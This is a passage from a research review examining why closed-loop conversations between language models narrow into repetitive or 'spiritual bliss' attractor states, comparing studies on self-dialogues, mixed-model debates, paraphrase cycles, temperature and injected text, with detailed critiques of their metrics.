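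The conversations stayed fairly close to where they began. Over the last 500 rounds, the average distance from the first ten rounds was 0.192, or an angle of about 36 degrees between the embeddings. The distance rose early but did not reliably grow in the second half. The effective number of topics fell from 2.38 in the first 100 rounds to 1.65 in the last 100, while the leading topic's share rose from 71% to 84%. But the vocabulary kept growing. In the last 200 rounds, the models produced 0.7 previously unused words per 100, about twice the rate expected from drawing words at random according to their frequency in the whole run.

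The fall in topics is the best evidence of narrowing here, because it does not depend on embeddings and it appeared in all 60 versions of the analysis, which varied the number of topics and the algorithm's random starting point. The Vendi score also fell, but only from 0.716 to 0.696.

The levelling-off is weaker evidence, because the distance would also level off if the text stayed varied. For example, the distance between a newspaper's first issue and its latest one soon stops growing, even though the paper prints something new every day. The 0.192 figure also depends on how much text goes into each embedding, because pooling ten rounds blurs the differences between messages. When Kong and colleagues compared single messages from four models, three of them among the original five, the average distance from the first message reached 0.458 by message 92.

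They also ran a single instance with no partner, removing the mention of other individuals from the prompt but keeping the memory. Each of four models read and extended its own output for 200 rounds, in three separate runs. The distance from the start again rose early and then more slowly. This counts against explanations that depend on two agreeable models encouraging each other. But the distance shows only that the monologues stayed near their openings, not that their range shrank. The monologues also had a small vocabulary, unlike the group conversations, so a partner seems to have added new words but not reliably new subjects.

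### The comparison with people

To judge whether such figures are unusual, Kong and colleagues gave each of six questions from the Reddit forum r/AskReddit to groups of three model instances and compared 20,000 tokens of the models' conversation with 20,000 tokens of the human comments. The average distance from the opening passage was 0.507 for people and 0.367 for models. The Vendi scores were 0.562 for people and 0.249 for models. Since each score came from 20 passages, the people expressed about eleven effectively different meanings and the models about five.

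The gap is large, but it can't show what outside input contributes. People who answer a question on Reddit already have separate lives, jobs and grievances before the thread begins. Many reply to the original post without answering, or even reading, the other comments. Kong and colleagues order the comments by time, so neighbouring comments may belong to different exchanges. A thread like this is closer to a set of survey answers than to a conversation, whereas each model instance reads and responds to what the others wrote.

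Correcting for the number of contributors reduced the gap in distance from 0.140 to 0.126 and the gap in Vendi scores from 0.313 to 0.225. This correction doesn't account for how much the contributors differ from one another or whether they had read the thread.

Their larger comparison, with 2,000 Reddit threads, makes the problem clearer. It gives the distance of each message from the first one:

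| Speakers | Message 2 | Message 92 |
|---|---|---|
| People on Reddit | 0.690 | 0.748 |
| Models | 0.283 | 0.458 |

Most of the difference between the models and the people was present by the second message, before a closed loop could have had much effect. After that, the models moved further from their starting point than the people did, and the gap shrank from 0.41 to 0.29. Keeping a conversation closed therefore explains at most a small part of the difference. Message length also explains some of it, since adjusting for length reduced the average gap from 0.33 to between 0.21 and 0.25.

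The trend in the matched comparison fits the missing-input explanation better. From the first 30% of the text to the last 30%, the Vendi score rose by 0.025 for people and fell by 0.015 for models. But these changes are small compared with the overall gap of 0.313, and they too could come from the speakers rather than from missing input.

Two experiments would separate these causes. In the first, many model instances would answer the same question without seeing one another's answers. If those answers were as similar as the messages in the loop, the loop would not be the cause of the similarity. In the second, three people would chat with one another, without phones, news or visitors, until they had written 20,000 tokens.

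### Conversations that travel to an ending

Kong and colleagues' conversations stayed near their openings, but the Claude Opus 4 self-dialogues moved from philosophy through gratitude to near-silence. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) looked for the same progression in seven other models. They ran five conversations per model, each between two instances of that model. The instances were told in the prompt that they were AI agents talking to each other, with "complete freedom to explore any topic, idea, or direction". Each conversation opened with "Hello!" and ran for 60 messages.

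Claude Sonnet 4.5 then read each transcript and assigned it to one of six phases. In order, these are ordinary exchanges, remarks about the conversation itself, philosophy, gratitude, spiritual language, and "symbolic compression", which means emoji, clipped phrases and repetition. Lopez-Sola and colleagues counted the last two phases as the spiritual bliss attractor.

Four of the models reached these phases within the first half of the conversation and stayed there: DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3 235B, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one Gemini conversation, the instances ended by exchanging the word "Presence" in square brackets. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly remained in earlier phases. However, at least one conversation from Grok or GPT-4.1 nano must have ended in bliss, because 21 of the 30 conversations did when Haiku is excluded.

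A conversation can be placed in a low phase and still become repetitive. In a Grok conversation that the judge placed in phase 1, the instances began by discussing how ideas move between disciplines and ended up inventing a lawsuit over a flood. Message after message opened with "Let's stay inside the flood docket and watch" and then added a new hearing, order or appeal. Two GPT-4.1 nano instances wrote a myth about a "First Weaver" and ended by offering to help each other turn it into a PDF. The six phases describe a single route, so a conversation that settles somewhere else looks as if it never left the start. The judge's instructions also described the drift toward spiritual talk as a documented pattern before asking for a classification, which may have made the judge more likely to find it.

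The Grok conversation doesn't fit the missing-input explanation well. The model kept inventing new details, such as court dates, without any outside source, but the subject and form of the messages stopped changing. A shortage of material can't explain that by itself, since the instances could have invented material about anything else just as easily.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues reduced the messages' embeddings to a few main axes. On one of these, the identity of the model explained 43% of the variation over the whole conversation and 72% from turn 20 onward, so on that axis the models became easier to tell apart as they went on talking. The axis covers only 7.4% of the total variation, but the result is evidence against their suggestion that the bliss attractor reflects "the dynamics of dialogue itself" and not a particular model or prompt.

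The opening mattered too. All five conversations that DeepSeek V4 Flash started from "Hello!" ended in bliss. Lopez-Sola and colleagues ran three others with the same prompt but an arithmetic problem in place of the greeting, and none reached bliss. Neither did two conversations in which the prompt described the instances as tax accountants, in one case ones who help clients evade taxes.

### An ending about being unable to end

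In the tests for Anthropic's April 2026 system card, 55% of Claude Mythos Preview's open-ended conversations ended in circular talk about being unable to conclude, according to *Section 7* of an online summary of the card. Newer Claude models no longer ended in bliss in these tests. The summary's *Overview* describes Mythos Preview's loops as coherent, in contrast to some earlier models' collapse into emoji.

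The subject of these loops comes from the set-up. The instances have finished, but the script keeps prompting them for another message, and the only new thing to discuss is that the conversation won't stop. If so, the loops may result from the lack of a way to leave rather than the lack of outside material. When Claude Opus 4 instances could end their conversations, they did so after about seven turns, before any mysticism appeared. Giving Mythos Preview the same option would show how much of the 55% disappears.

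The model's ordinary habits may also contribute. *Section 7* describes Mythos Preview as inclined to wind down conversations earlier than users expect, even on engaging topics. Two instances with this inclination and no way to act on it could well end up discussing it, which would fit Scott Alexander's account of amplified biases.

When a user sent only "hi" over and over, Mythos Preview wrote elaborate serial stories with recurring characters and ceremonies to mark milestones, according to *Overview*. Each "hi" adds hardly any information, but it does show that someone is there, apparently waiting for something. This suggests that the model can keep producing material with very little to work from, although the stories had recurring themes, such as loneliness.

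### Does a topic-free start lie near the ending?

Kong and colleagues' conversations stayed near the beginning, while Lopez-Sola and colleagues' moved away from it to a characteristic end. Much of this conflict may come from where each study placed the beginning. Kong and colleagues' fifteen runs contain about 104,000 messages, or roughly seven per round, so the first ten rounds, which serve as their starting point, hold about 69 messages. That is more than an entire conversation in Lopez-Sola and colleagues' study. If a group moved from greetings to a characteristic theme in 30 messages, the whole change would fall within those ten rounds, and all later text would seem to have stayed close to the opening.

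The single-message comparison somewhat supports this reading. Between messages 2 and 92, or in about the first 13 rounds, the models' distance from the first message rose from 0.28 to 0.46. Kong and colleagues' models may still just drift less. Their experiment used different models and a different prompt, limited each message to 200 tokens, and had three speakers instead of two. Computing the distances message by message through the first ten rounds, and scoring those rounds for theme, would settle the question.

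A second possibility is that the models start close to the themes they already tend toward because nobody gives them a topic. In the restoring-force equation, a conversation that starts at *m*, the level toward which it tends, stays there whether the pull is strong or weak. Little movement from the start is therefore consistent with a strong attractor, but also with no attractor and little else to move the conversation.

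The transcripts suggest that openings without a topic are far from neutral. In its first message after "Hello!", a Claude Sonnet 4.5 instance expressed fascination with two AI agents meeting in open dialogue. By the second message of its exchange, a Gemini instance had compared the pair to two mirrors facing each other. In Kong and colleagues' runs of Phi-4, the instances had an infinite space at their disposal but talked like assistants waiting for a task. Their text fell into two clusters, both of which appeared in all three runs. The words that distinguished one cluster were "clarify", "context" and "guidance", and those that distinguished the other included "feedback", "implement" and "plan".

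Across the five models, these clusters were also close together, with an average distance of 0.162 between their centres. Cluster membership varied more between runs than between early and late rounds, and runs did not move through the clusters in a common order. Runs seem to have settled early into one of several similar clusters and often stayed there, rather than moving gradually toward a shared endpoint.

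A better test would start one model on many very different subjects, add nothing afterwards, and check whether the conversations are more alike at the end than at the start. DeepSeek's arithmetic conversations are a small version of this test. They started far from mysticism and had not reached it after 60 messages, so either the pull toward mysticism is weak at that distance or the opening started them near a different attractor.

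### Loops with a fixed instruction

An experimenter can also keep the loop closed to new material but change the task the model must perform on its own text, so that it can't choose the subject.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, asked models to paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase the result, for 15 rounds, showing them only the latest version each time. Although a long sentence has a huge number of possible paraphrases, the models soon began to alternate between two similar sets of wordings, so that each version resembled the one from two rounds earlier. To score this, Wang and colleagues measured the share of the text that would have to change to turn one version into the version two rounds away, averaged it over the rounds, and subtracted it from 1, so an exact two-step cycle scores 1. The English scores range from 0.60 for Llama3-70B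 to 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. A single paraphrase differs from its source by about 0.68, which would correspond to a score of 0.32, so even the weakest cycle is clear.

The instruction explains much of this pattern. The model has to change the wording, so it can't repeat the latest version. But it has only that version to work from, so it may return to the one before, which is a good paraphrase of it. When Wang and colleagues also showed the model the previous version and required the new one to differ from both, the cycle lengthened to three steps. Changing the task had changed the form of the attractor without any outside input.

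Their procedure also made repetition more likely, because at each round they generated ten candidates and continued with the most probable one. Choosing a candidate at random instead weakened the cycles with little loss of meaning. But the pattern persisted when they rotated between four prompts or among four models, and it also appeared in other tasks that a model can more or less reverse, such as translating a paragraph into another language and back.

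The cycles in these paraphrasing loops are only in the wording. A paraphrase is supposed to keep its meaning, so a lack of new ideas shows that the model followed the instruction. These results are good evidence that models reuse favoured phrasings, but we can infer little from them about whether a free conversation would run out of subjects.

Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, compared two instructions. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model rewrote a sentence about music connecting people across cultures 50 times, again seeing only the latest version. One instruction was to produce a slightly more natural version with exactly the same meaning. The other was to summarise the text and then completely negate its main idea in an abstract way. Tacheny measured similarity on a scale fitted to human judgements, where 1 means the same meaning.

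Under the rewriting prompt, successive sentences had an average similarity above 0.85, similarity to the original settled near 0.75, and Tacheny's method found stable clusters. Under the negating prompt, successive sentences had an average similarity below 0.5, similarity to the original was mostly below 0.2, and the method found no clusters. Tacheny concludes that the prompt determines whether such a loop contracts or explores.

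The contrast between the prompts is convincing, but the evidence that the negating loop was exploring is weaker. A run of sentences counted as a cluster only if each sentence had a similarity of at least 0.8 to the next, with brief lapses allowed. A prompt that demands negation makes such a run very unlikely. A loop that alternated between "music unites people" and "music divides people" would be completely repetitive, yet it would contain no cluster by this definition. Tacheny also recorded no oscillation, but the definition of oscillation requires clusters too. The low similarity to the original sentence shows only that the loop did not keep returning to it. Comparing each sentence with the one two steps earlier, as Wang and colleagues did, would show whether the loop was exploring or going back and forth.

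### Is closure enough?

None of these loops received outside input, yet one pair of models ended in silence, another in a flood lawsuit, another in instructions for a PDF, and many Mythos Preview pairs in complaints about being unable to finish. The lack of input can't explain these differences, because all the loops shared it. The model, the opening and the instruction each affected the outcome, in some cases with the other two held fixed. A lack of outside input is therefore not enough to produce any particular theme, including bliss.

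Kong and colleagues' results support this, since the models' conversations did not become alike even where the overall narrowing was similar. Between early and late rounds, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.6 Luna moved toward more collectivist language, while GPT-4-mini and Phi-4 moved toward more individualist language. A classifier trained on separate runs also kept identifying which of the five main models had written a message. It gave the right model an average probability of 0.72 for GPT-4-mini and 0.99 for Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 0.20 for guessing.

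The evidence better supports the more modest claim that closure is sufficient for some kind of narrowing. The average number of topics fell in Kong and colleagues' runs, paraphrases fell into cycles, and even the conversations that avoided bliss could settle into a formula. Tacheny's negating loop comes closest to an exception, but its test could have missed a cycle. The support is still uneven. Grok's and GPT-4.1 nano's conversations took a different path in each run, so any narrowing within them did not lead to a common ending.

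But the lack of outside input may not cause the convergence seen in every closed loop. The free conversations also had no purpose and, in most cases, no way to end, and their speakers were models trained as assistants. The paraphrasing loops had a purpose, but it excluded new ideas. Kong and colleagues' single-instance runs rule out only one other explanation, that convergence requires a partner. To show that missing input is the cause, an experimenter would have to give the same models outside input under the same prompt and find that their conversations stayed broad.

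## A different model as the source of new material

In a self-dialogue, both speakers have the same tendencies, so each message is much like what its recipient would have written anyway. Replacing one speaker with a different model changes this, even though the conversation still receives no outside input. The new model was trained differently, may supply facts that the first model lacks, and will word things differently.

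A dialogue between two different models only partly tests whether self-talking models converge because they lack outside input. If mixed dialogues stayed varied where self-dialogues narrowed, text that is new to the model reading it would be enough to prevent convergence, whatever its source. If mixed dialogues narrowed too, lack of input could still be the cause, but the missing input would have to be information about the world. The second model may also add less new material than expected, because developers train most models on overlapping web text and then turn them into similar assistants.

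Suppose, in the restoring-force equation, that model A tends toward 0, model B tends toward 1, and each message closes a fifth of the gap to its author's level. The conversation eventually alternates between 0.44 after A's messages and 0.56 after B's. If A instead closes 40% of the gap and B only 10%, it alternates between 0.13 and 0.22, much nearer to A's level. Here, the distance from the settled pattern shrinks by 46% with every two messages, compared with 64% if A talked to itself and 19% if B did. This simple equation suggests that a partner changes where the conversation ends and slows convergence for one model while speeding it up for the other.

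### Where mixed debates end

Ting-Wen Ko and Jonas Geiping looked for such endings in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*. They ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, some between two instances of one model and some between different models. Each debate opened with a neutral statement about the topic. One speaker had instructions to support a position and the other to oppose it, and each had a list of reasons in its system prompt.

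Endings were compared by computing an embedding of each speaker's last message and subtracting the average embedding of all messages on that topic. This removes most of the difference between topics such as taxes and schools. In the same-model debates, the models began close together and moved apart, each toward its own region. Repeated runs of some models returned to similar regions. The regions also appeared when both speakers had the neutral role of "discussant", so they do not depend on assigned sides.

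The plots and repeated runs are better evidence for these regions than the separation score. The score is the average squared distance between a model's endings and those of its nearest neighbour, divided by the spread of the model's own endings. It ranges from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash, and Ko and Geiping take any value above 1 as a sign of separation. But the score is always at least 1, because the average squared distance between two sets of points includes the spread of both. If two models each have endings at −1 and +1, their regions coincide, but the average squared distance between them is 2 and the spread is 1, so the score is 2. Four of the eight models score below 2.

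For the mixed debates, they drew a line from A's ending with itself to B's ending with itself, and measured how far along it A's ending with B fell. This distance, the pull, is 0 if A ended where it usually does and 1 if it moved all the way to B's level. Most endings fell in between, and the average pull ranged from 0.27 for Claude Haiku to 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano. The endings also lay well to the side of the line, by 0.73 to 0.89 of its length on average.

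Numbers like these could appear even if the partner had no influence. In the 384-dimensional space of the embeddings, three random draws from one cloud of points are all roughly the same distance apart. They form a roughly equilateral triangle, so the third point is level with the midpoint of the line between the other two, and its distance from that line is 0.87 of the line's length. The right baseline would replace the mixed run with a second run of A with itself. Some of the same-model debates were repeated, so this baseline would be easy to compute for those models.

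Other results in the study are harder to explain by chance. Two models' final messages were 23.6% closer on average when they debated each other than when each debated itself. Random scatter would not bring them closer, though part of this must come from the two speakers answering each other. The figure ranged from 68% for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano to −1.3% for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash, which ended slightly further apart.

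The influence was also unequal. Claude Haiku pulled each of its five partners more than they pulled it, by 0.54 with Nemotron but only 0.04 with Qwen 3.5. In self-talk, Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than the other models did, scoring 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, with Qwen next at 0.12. Models paired with Haiku also had larger increases in this score than models paired with any other partner. A separate model assigned the scores by reading the messages, so the evidence from these scores does not depend on the geometry. The evidence that GPT-4.1 nano is especially easy to move is weaker, because it was paired with only one other model, GPT-4o mini, a close relative from the same company.

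Grok's messages became more like its partners' in this space even while it held to an extreme position, so moving closer did not always mean agreeing. Ko and Geiping ran the neutral-role control only within single models, so the unequal pull may depend on the models having sides to defend. They measured where the debates ended but not how varied they were along the way, so their results bear on whether a different model redirects a conversation, but not on whether it delays convergence.

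### Two base models

*Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact in a Multi-Agentic Setup* (Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues, 2025) looked directly for repetition. The researchers connected two base models, Mistral Nemo Base 2407 and Llama 2 13B, which are trained to continue text but not to act as assistants, and gave them no instructions. Each model received only the other's latest output, of at most 50 tokens, and continued it. The researchers ran 50 conversations of 25 turns (50 messages) each, with opening sentences taken from Wikipedia, news articles, scientific papers, novels and GPT-4o.

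The researchers read the transcripts and judged that 35 of the 50 conversations fell into repetition. One conversation started with train stations at night, moved to coffee shops and turned into a list that began "I like to go to the local grocery store" and went on to the pharmacy, the post office, the library and the bank. Once one model produced such a pattern, the other usually continued it.

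Both models were base models that had not learned to be agreeable, to thank a partner or to wait for a task, so repetition between different models does not require assistant training. A base model treats the incoming text as the start of a document, and the most likely continuation of a list of similar sentences is another similar sentence. The partner's different training does little to change this. Because neither model was an assistant, the result does little to explain why assistants end up expressing gratitude or mysticism.

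The short memory probably helped the loops last. When a 50-token message is all errands, the next model has only errands to continue from, and it cannot return to the train station because that sentence is no longer in its input. In a typical self-dialogue, chat models still have the opening in context. The 70% rate may therefore be too high for them, or is at least weak evidence of what their rate would be.

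The other 15 conversations ended without a repetitive loop, although some changed subject abruptly, with code, lists or numbers appearing unexpectedly. They are evidence against the claim that closed loops always become repetitive within 50 messages, but they may not have stayed varied. Some of the 35 began repeating only in their last few turns, so a few of the 15 may have ended before repetition could begin. Maiti and colleagues ran no conversations between two copies of Mistral or two copies of Llama, so their results can't show whether the different partner delayed repetition, hastened it or made no difference.

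### Three model families in one group

Kong and colleagues compared a mixed-model group with single-model groups. They put one instance each of GPT-4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Phi-4 in their topic-free setting for three runs of 200 rounds. They kept the prompts, memory and other settings the same as in the groups with three instances of one model.

Mixing model families did not move conversations further from their starting points. The average distance was 0.011 lower than in the single-model groups, with a standard error of 0.023, which is compatible with a gain of up to about 0.04 but not with a large one. Separate runs of a mixed group were also more alike than separate runs of a single model, by 0.086 on the same kind of scale.

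The levels late in the runs suggest something more specific:

| Group | Late-stage diversity |
|---|---|
| Three instances of Phi-4 | 0.405 |
| Three instances of GPT-4-mini | 0.346 |
| One of each of the three models | 0.249 |
| Three instances of DeepSeek-V3 | 0.219 |

The mixed group's diversity score was much closer to DeepSeek-V3's than to 0.323, the average of the other three groups, which one might expect if the models contributed equally. DeepSeek-V3 may have pulled the other models toward its own habits, as Claude Haiku seems to have done in the debates. But diversity scores need not average in this way, and three mixed runs are too few to conclude much from. A better test would be to check which model's vocabulary and subjects spread through the group.

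Kong and colleagues describe the comparison as exploratory, partly because they pooled the single-model groups into one baseline. Their main measure, distance from the start, could also miss an increase in the number of topics, which they counted only in the long single-model runs. Still, the three partners, each from a different company, produced no visible improvement, and they should have produced some if a different partner were a good substitute for outside input.

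### Grok, Claude and a new colour

The most inventive mixed conversation in *models have some pretty funny attractor states* paired Grok with Claude Sonnet. Sonnet proposed imagining a colour nobody had seen. Grok named it "synchroil", and the two then wrote a five-clause covenant in its honour, performed a "rite of encoding" and composed a prompt meant to spread the idea to other AI systems. Much of the vocabulary was new, but every addition elaborated the same idea in an increasingly ceremonial style, much as Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2 had done with consciousness.

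Sonnet then broke off to warn that they were "iterating on our own outputs" and might be losing the noise that produces novelty. This warning is close to the missing-input explanation, but it is poor evidence for it, because a model can repeat a familiar idea about feedback loops without knowing why its own conversation narrowed. The next messages are more informative, because they show that noticing the loop gave the pair a reason to stop but no new subject. Grok accepted the diagnosis in the same ornate style, and the two models exchanged wave emoji and the line "Synchroil rests".

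The post describes three mixed pairings. One went from concrete topics to "techno-spiritual jazz" and an endless farewell ceremony. Another turned a big question into a governance framework and then kept refining its procedures, which resembles how GPT-5.2 behaves with itself. In the third, talk about AI experience grew more metaphorical, and goodbyes took up 30–50% of the turns, which would be 9 to 15 messages in a 30-turn conversation. The pairings ended differently, but none of these descriptions suggests a conversation that kept finding new subjects.

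### What the compression ratios can show

One reader of the post measured how repetitive the published conversations were by running a general-purpose compressor on the files and dividing each file's original size by its compressed size. Compressors replace repeated text with short references, so a repetitive file has a high ratio. The six files from mixed pairs had ratios between 3.2 and 3.8. Most same-model files from leading models had ratios between 9 and 12, and files from some smaller or partly trained models had ratios above 50. Another commenter took the low ratios as a sign that mixed pairs have the richest conversations.

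That conclusion requires the files to be comparable, and nothing shows that they are. The same-model runs used five openings, so those files should hold five conversations each. The post doesn't give a number for the mixed pairs, and the reader listed neither conversation counts nor file sizes. The number of conversations matters because a compressor also finds repetition between them. Suppose each conversation shrinks by a factor of 3.5 when compressed alone. If a file holds five of them, and half the text of each of the last four already appears in the first, the whole file shrinks by a factor of about 5.8, even though no single conversation is more repetitive.

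The way the files store the messages could have an even larger effect. Ordinary English prose shrinks by a factor of roughly three to four when compressed. If a file held both speakers' versions of the transcript and a shared log, text that normally has a compression ratio of 3.5 would have a ratio of about 10.5. The mixed files look like normal text stored once, and the same-model files look like normal text stored about three times.

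The same-model files strengthen this suspicion. The post describes Claude Opus 4.5 as less prone to getting stuck than other models, but its file scored 11.7, above one of the two GPT-5.2 files and well above both Gemini 3 files. Files in which one instance played a human user, and the conversation covered spreadsheets, video games and fantasy football, still scored about 10. A Llama file scored only 1.2, which is far too low for normal prose, and probably held almost no text. Very high ratios do seem to identify models that repeated whole paragraphs word for word, but the gap between 3.5 and 10 cannot show that mixed pairs stay more varied.

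A fair version would compress one conversation at a time, store each message once, and cut all conversations to the same length. It would also need to separate repetition within a conversation from a model's general style, as Kong and colleagues did by comparing a run's own history with another run's.

### Redirection or delay

The best-supported effect of a different partner is that it redirects the conversation. Claude Haiku's partners took up its habit of commenting on the conversation, and the synchroil covenant needed contributions from both Grok and Claude. A different partner did not reliably prevent narrowing, since most of the base-model conversations ended in repetition and the three-family groups ranged no further than the others. These results count against the idea that a conversation stays varied as long as each message is new to its reader. They don't settle whether information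 from the outside world would prevent narrowing more reliably.

None of these experiments measured how long matched conversations took to narrow, so it remains unknown whether a different partner delays convergence. An experimenter could run model A with itself, model B with itself, and A with B from the same openings, and count the messages until variety falls below a fixed level. If the mixed pair lasted longer than only one of the self-dialogues, that would prove little, because the restoring-force equation already places it between the two. If it outlasted both, that would show that the partner's novelty had an effect beyond the two models' separate habits.

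## Adding randomness, unrelated text or news

A partner model's messages are new to the model reading them, but they still come from inside the conversation. Researchers have also tried three other kinds of novelty. A higher temperature makes word choice more random. An unrelated passage gives the models real content on another subject. News gives them facts that could change what is worth saying next.

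The passage and the news are external input, but the randomness is not. A roll of a fair die yields about 2.6 bits of information, but none of it is about the outside world. If randomness alone kept conversations varied, closed loops would not have to converge, which would weaken the missing-input explanation. If randomness doesn't help, the models may need outside information, or possibly nothing would help.

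### More random words

The program divides each token's raw score by the temperature before converting the scores into probabilities. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities, and a little flattening can matter a lot because thousands of tokens would make no sense at any given point. Suppose that at temperature 1 a sensible token has a probability of 90%, and 10,000 senseless ones share the other 10% equally. The program then picks a senseless token 3% of the time at temperature 0.9, 43% at 1.2, and 97% at 2.

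Kong and colleagues ran their topic-free groups at temperatures of 0, 0.5, 0.9 (their standard setting), 1.2 and 2. They used four models, with three runs of 200 rounds for each model and setting. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 had these effects on two of the models:

| Measure | Phi-4 | GPT-4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | about 36 times larger | about 21 times larger |
| Distance from the conversation's start | 0.15 to 0.02 | 0.11 to 0.03 |
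| Distance between separate runs | 0.45 to 0.02 | 0.27 to 0.04 |

The fall in distance is probably an effect of the measure rather than a sign that randomness narrowed the conversations. At temperature 2 the text was often incoherent, and one GPT-4-mini message mixed scraps of several languages and alphabets in a single line. If the first ten rounds are already incoherent, later incoherent text will not be far from them in meaning, and incoherent text from another run will look much the same. Kong and colleagues rightly decline to conclude that a higher temperature reduces diversity in general, but their result does show that a conversation can gain a huge number of new words without gaining any new ideas.

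The moderate settings are a better test of whether extra randomness helps. DeepSeek-V3 moved furthest from its start at 1.2, GPT-4-mini at 0.5, and GPT-5.6 Luna and Phi-4 at the standard 0.9. None of the gains over the standard setting remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. With three runs per setting, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but whether a higher or lower setting worked better also varied by model.

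Separate runs still differed at temperature 0. Kong and colleagues attribute this to the agents' names, which they reassigned for each run and which appeared in the transcript. A few arbitrary characters at the start can therefore send conversations in different directions, even when word choice isn't random. Different names make separate conversations less alike, but they don't keep any one conversation varied.

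### Steering away from the past

Randomness doesn't push a conversation in any particular direction, so Kong and colleagues also tried steering it away from its recent content. At each step, their avoidance decoder took the 5 to 15 most likely tokens from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, penalised those that would make the message resemble any of up to six messages from the previous three rounds, and picked the highest-scoring token. The vocabulary grew, but the average distance from the start was 0.110, compared with 0.144 under standard decoding. Separate runs also became more alike, with an average distance between them of 0.108 instead of 0.214. Of the two differences in distance, only the one between runs was statistically reliable.

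The decoder always took the top-scoring token, while the standard runs sampled at temperature 0.9. The loss of randomness, rather than the added penalty, may therefore explain part of the fall. The penalty covered only three rounds, so a group could return to an old subject in the fourth without being penalized.

Ono Filho (2026), in *Interrupting the Loop*, found a similar gap between words and ideas with a decoder that favoured improbable tokens. The decoder roughly doubled the rate of four-token sequences absent from the model's training text. But when a model kept continuing its own text, the decoder had no detectable advantage over ordinary sampling at the level of ideas.

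Another approach is to remove old messages. Kong and colleagues switched off the long-term memory in GPT-4-mini groups, so the agents no longer received messages retrieved from earlier rounds. The vocabulary grew again, but the conversations stayed closer to their starts, and the distance between separate runs fell by 0.178. This suggests that old messages were not the main cause of the narrowing, although the agents still saw the most recent rounds, which may be enough to sustain repetition. The runs may have become more alike because the memory held details specific to each conversation, and without them each group returned to the model's typical responses.

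Keeping the memory but choosing its contents more carefully did no better. A program spread the retrieved messages over recent, middle and distant rounds, removed near-duplicates, and stopped the same message from appearing round after round. The messages still all came from the same conversation, and none of the four models moved reliably further from its start.

Kong and colleagues made the most forceful attempt, changing Qwen-7B's weights during the conversation. They used reinforcement learning to reward messages that differed in meaning from recent ones, from the opening and from what the other agents were writing. The distance from the first ten rounds rose by 0.403, the largest gain in the study. When they measured from rounds 11–20 instead, the gain was only 0.094 and no longer reliable, so most of the movement had happened at the very beginning. In one run, the agents ended up repeating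 "next step" in Chinese and English, mixed with fragments of code.

### Unrelated passages

Kong and colleagues tested outside text on three groups of GPT-4-mini agents, running each group for 200 rounds. Every 30 rounds, or about six times per run, they added unrelated passages to the agents' prompts. They did not store these passages in the agents' memory, though any reply that mentioned one would presumably have entered the history. The conversations changed when a passage appeared and then returned to low diversity, as the restoring-force equation predicts for temporary input.

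Excluding the disturbances themselves, the disturbed runs had an average distance of 0.203 from the first ten rounds. The regression puts them 0.052 above undisturbed runs of the same model, GPT-4-mini, which suggests an undisturbed level of about 0.15. An increase of a third would be useful, but the standard error is 0.042, so the true effect could be anything from a slight fall to nearly a doubling. The disturbances also did not make the runs measurably more different from one another, as the difference of −0.017 is well within the noise.

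The experiment is decent evidence against the idea that any disturbance will permanently end convergence. It is much weaker evidence that outside input doesn't help, because the passages were irrelevant and soon disappeared from the prompt, and the agents had no reason to use them.

### Relevance and memory

An experiment with a single model separates the effects of relevance and memory more clearly. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) had OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini extend a transcript for 30 steps and inserted a piece of text once along the way. Kaplanski then clustered the endings by meaning and checked whether each disturbed run ended in a different cluster from its undisturbed counterpart. Two undisturbed runs from the same opening ended in different clusters about 35% of the time, so a disturbance counts as having an effect only if the rate for disturbed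 runs is clearly higher.

When 5 to 400 tokens of off-topic text were inserted, the endings differed 22–26% of the time, which is no more than chance. When the inserted text was written to pass as the next part of the transcript, the rate rose with its length and levelled off near 67%. A model can ignore a passage that doesn't fit the conversation and is more likely to continue one that does. The passages in Kong and colleagues' experiment were unrelated to the conversation, which is a serious limitation.

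Kaplanski also ran a version with two speakers, in which the rate was 62% with only five tokens of neutral text. Five tokens are hardly enough to introduce a subject, so much of this may reflect how easily such dialogues diverge without added text.

How long the change lasted depended on how much of the transcript the model could see. In one arm, the model saw only the latest 12,000 characters, so the inserted text usually dropped out of view within 10 to 15 steps. Even with 400 tokens of on-topic text, only 36% of runs moved out of their original cluster and were still outside it at the end. In the other arm, the whole transcript stayed in view, and the rate reached about 50% at 400 tokens and 75–80% at 1,500. The first arm therefore tests transient input and the second tests sustained input. The fair comparison is at 400 tokens, where keeping the text in view raised the rate from 36% to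 about 50%, because the 75–80% rate also reflects a longer insertion.

When Kaplanski filled the large insertions with different passages, 74–79% of runs left their original cluster for good, compared with 54–58% when one passage was repeated. This fits the prediction that input must keep changing to keep a conversation moving. But the figures show where runs ended up, not how varied they were, so they also count runs that left a loop about one topic for a loop about another.

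### A new subject without new facts

Ono Filho interrupted a loop far more often. The main experiment gave Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a model without assistant training, one sentence, such as a line about a town with two clocks. The model then continued its own text for 4,500 tokens, with the end-of-text token blocked. Without interruptions, it soon began repeating itself, in one case writing "Highly recommended." for 2,000 tokens.

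In the most important condition, a program inserted the beginning of a new sentence every few hundred tokens, such as "Meanwhile, in a city with no name,". The model received no sign that it had not written these words itself. After a passage about a baker counting loaves, it went on from this opening to an old woman at a window with a strange cat. Another model, Claude Opus 5, then rated how surprising short stretches of the generated text were, from 0 to 10, without scoring the inserted words. Ono Filho averaged the scores over ten opening sentences:

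| What the program did | Judged surprise |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 |
| Penalised recently used tokens | 1.60 |
| Penalty, plus a paragraph break every 300 tokens | 1.47 |
| Penalty, plus a passage from the model's own past every 150 tokens | 1.51 |
| Penalty, plus a new subject every 300 tokens | 2.90 |
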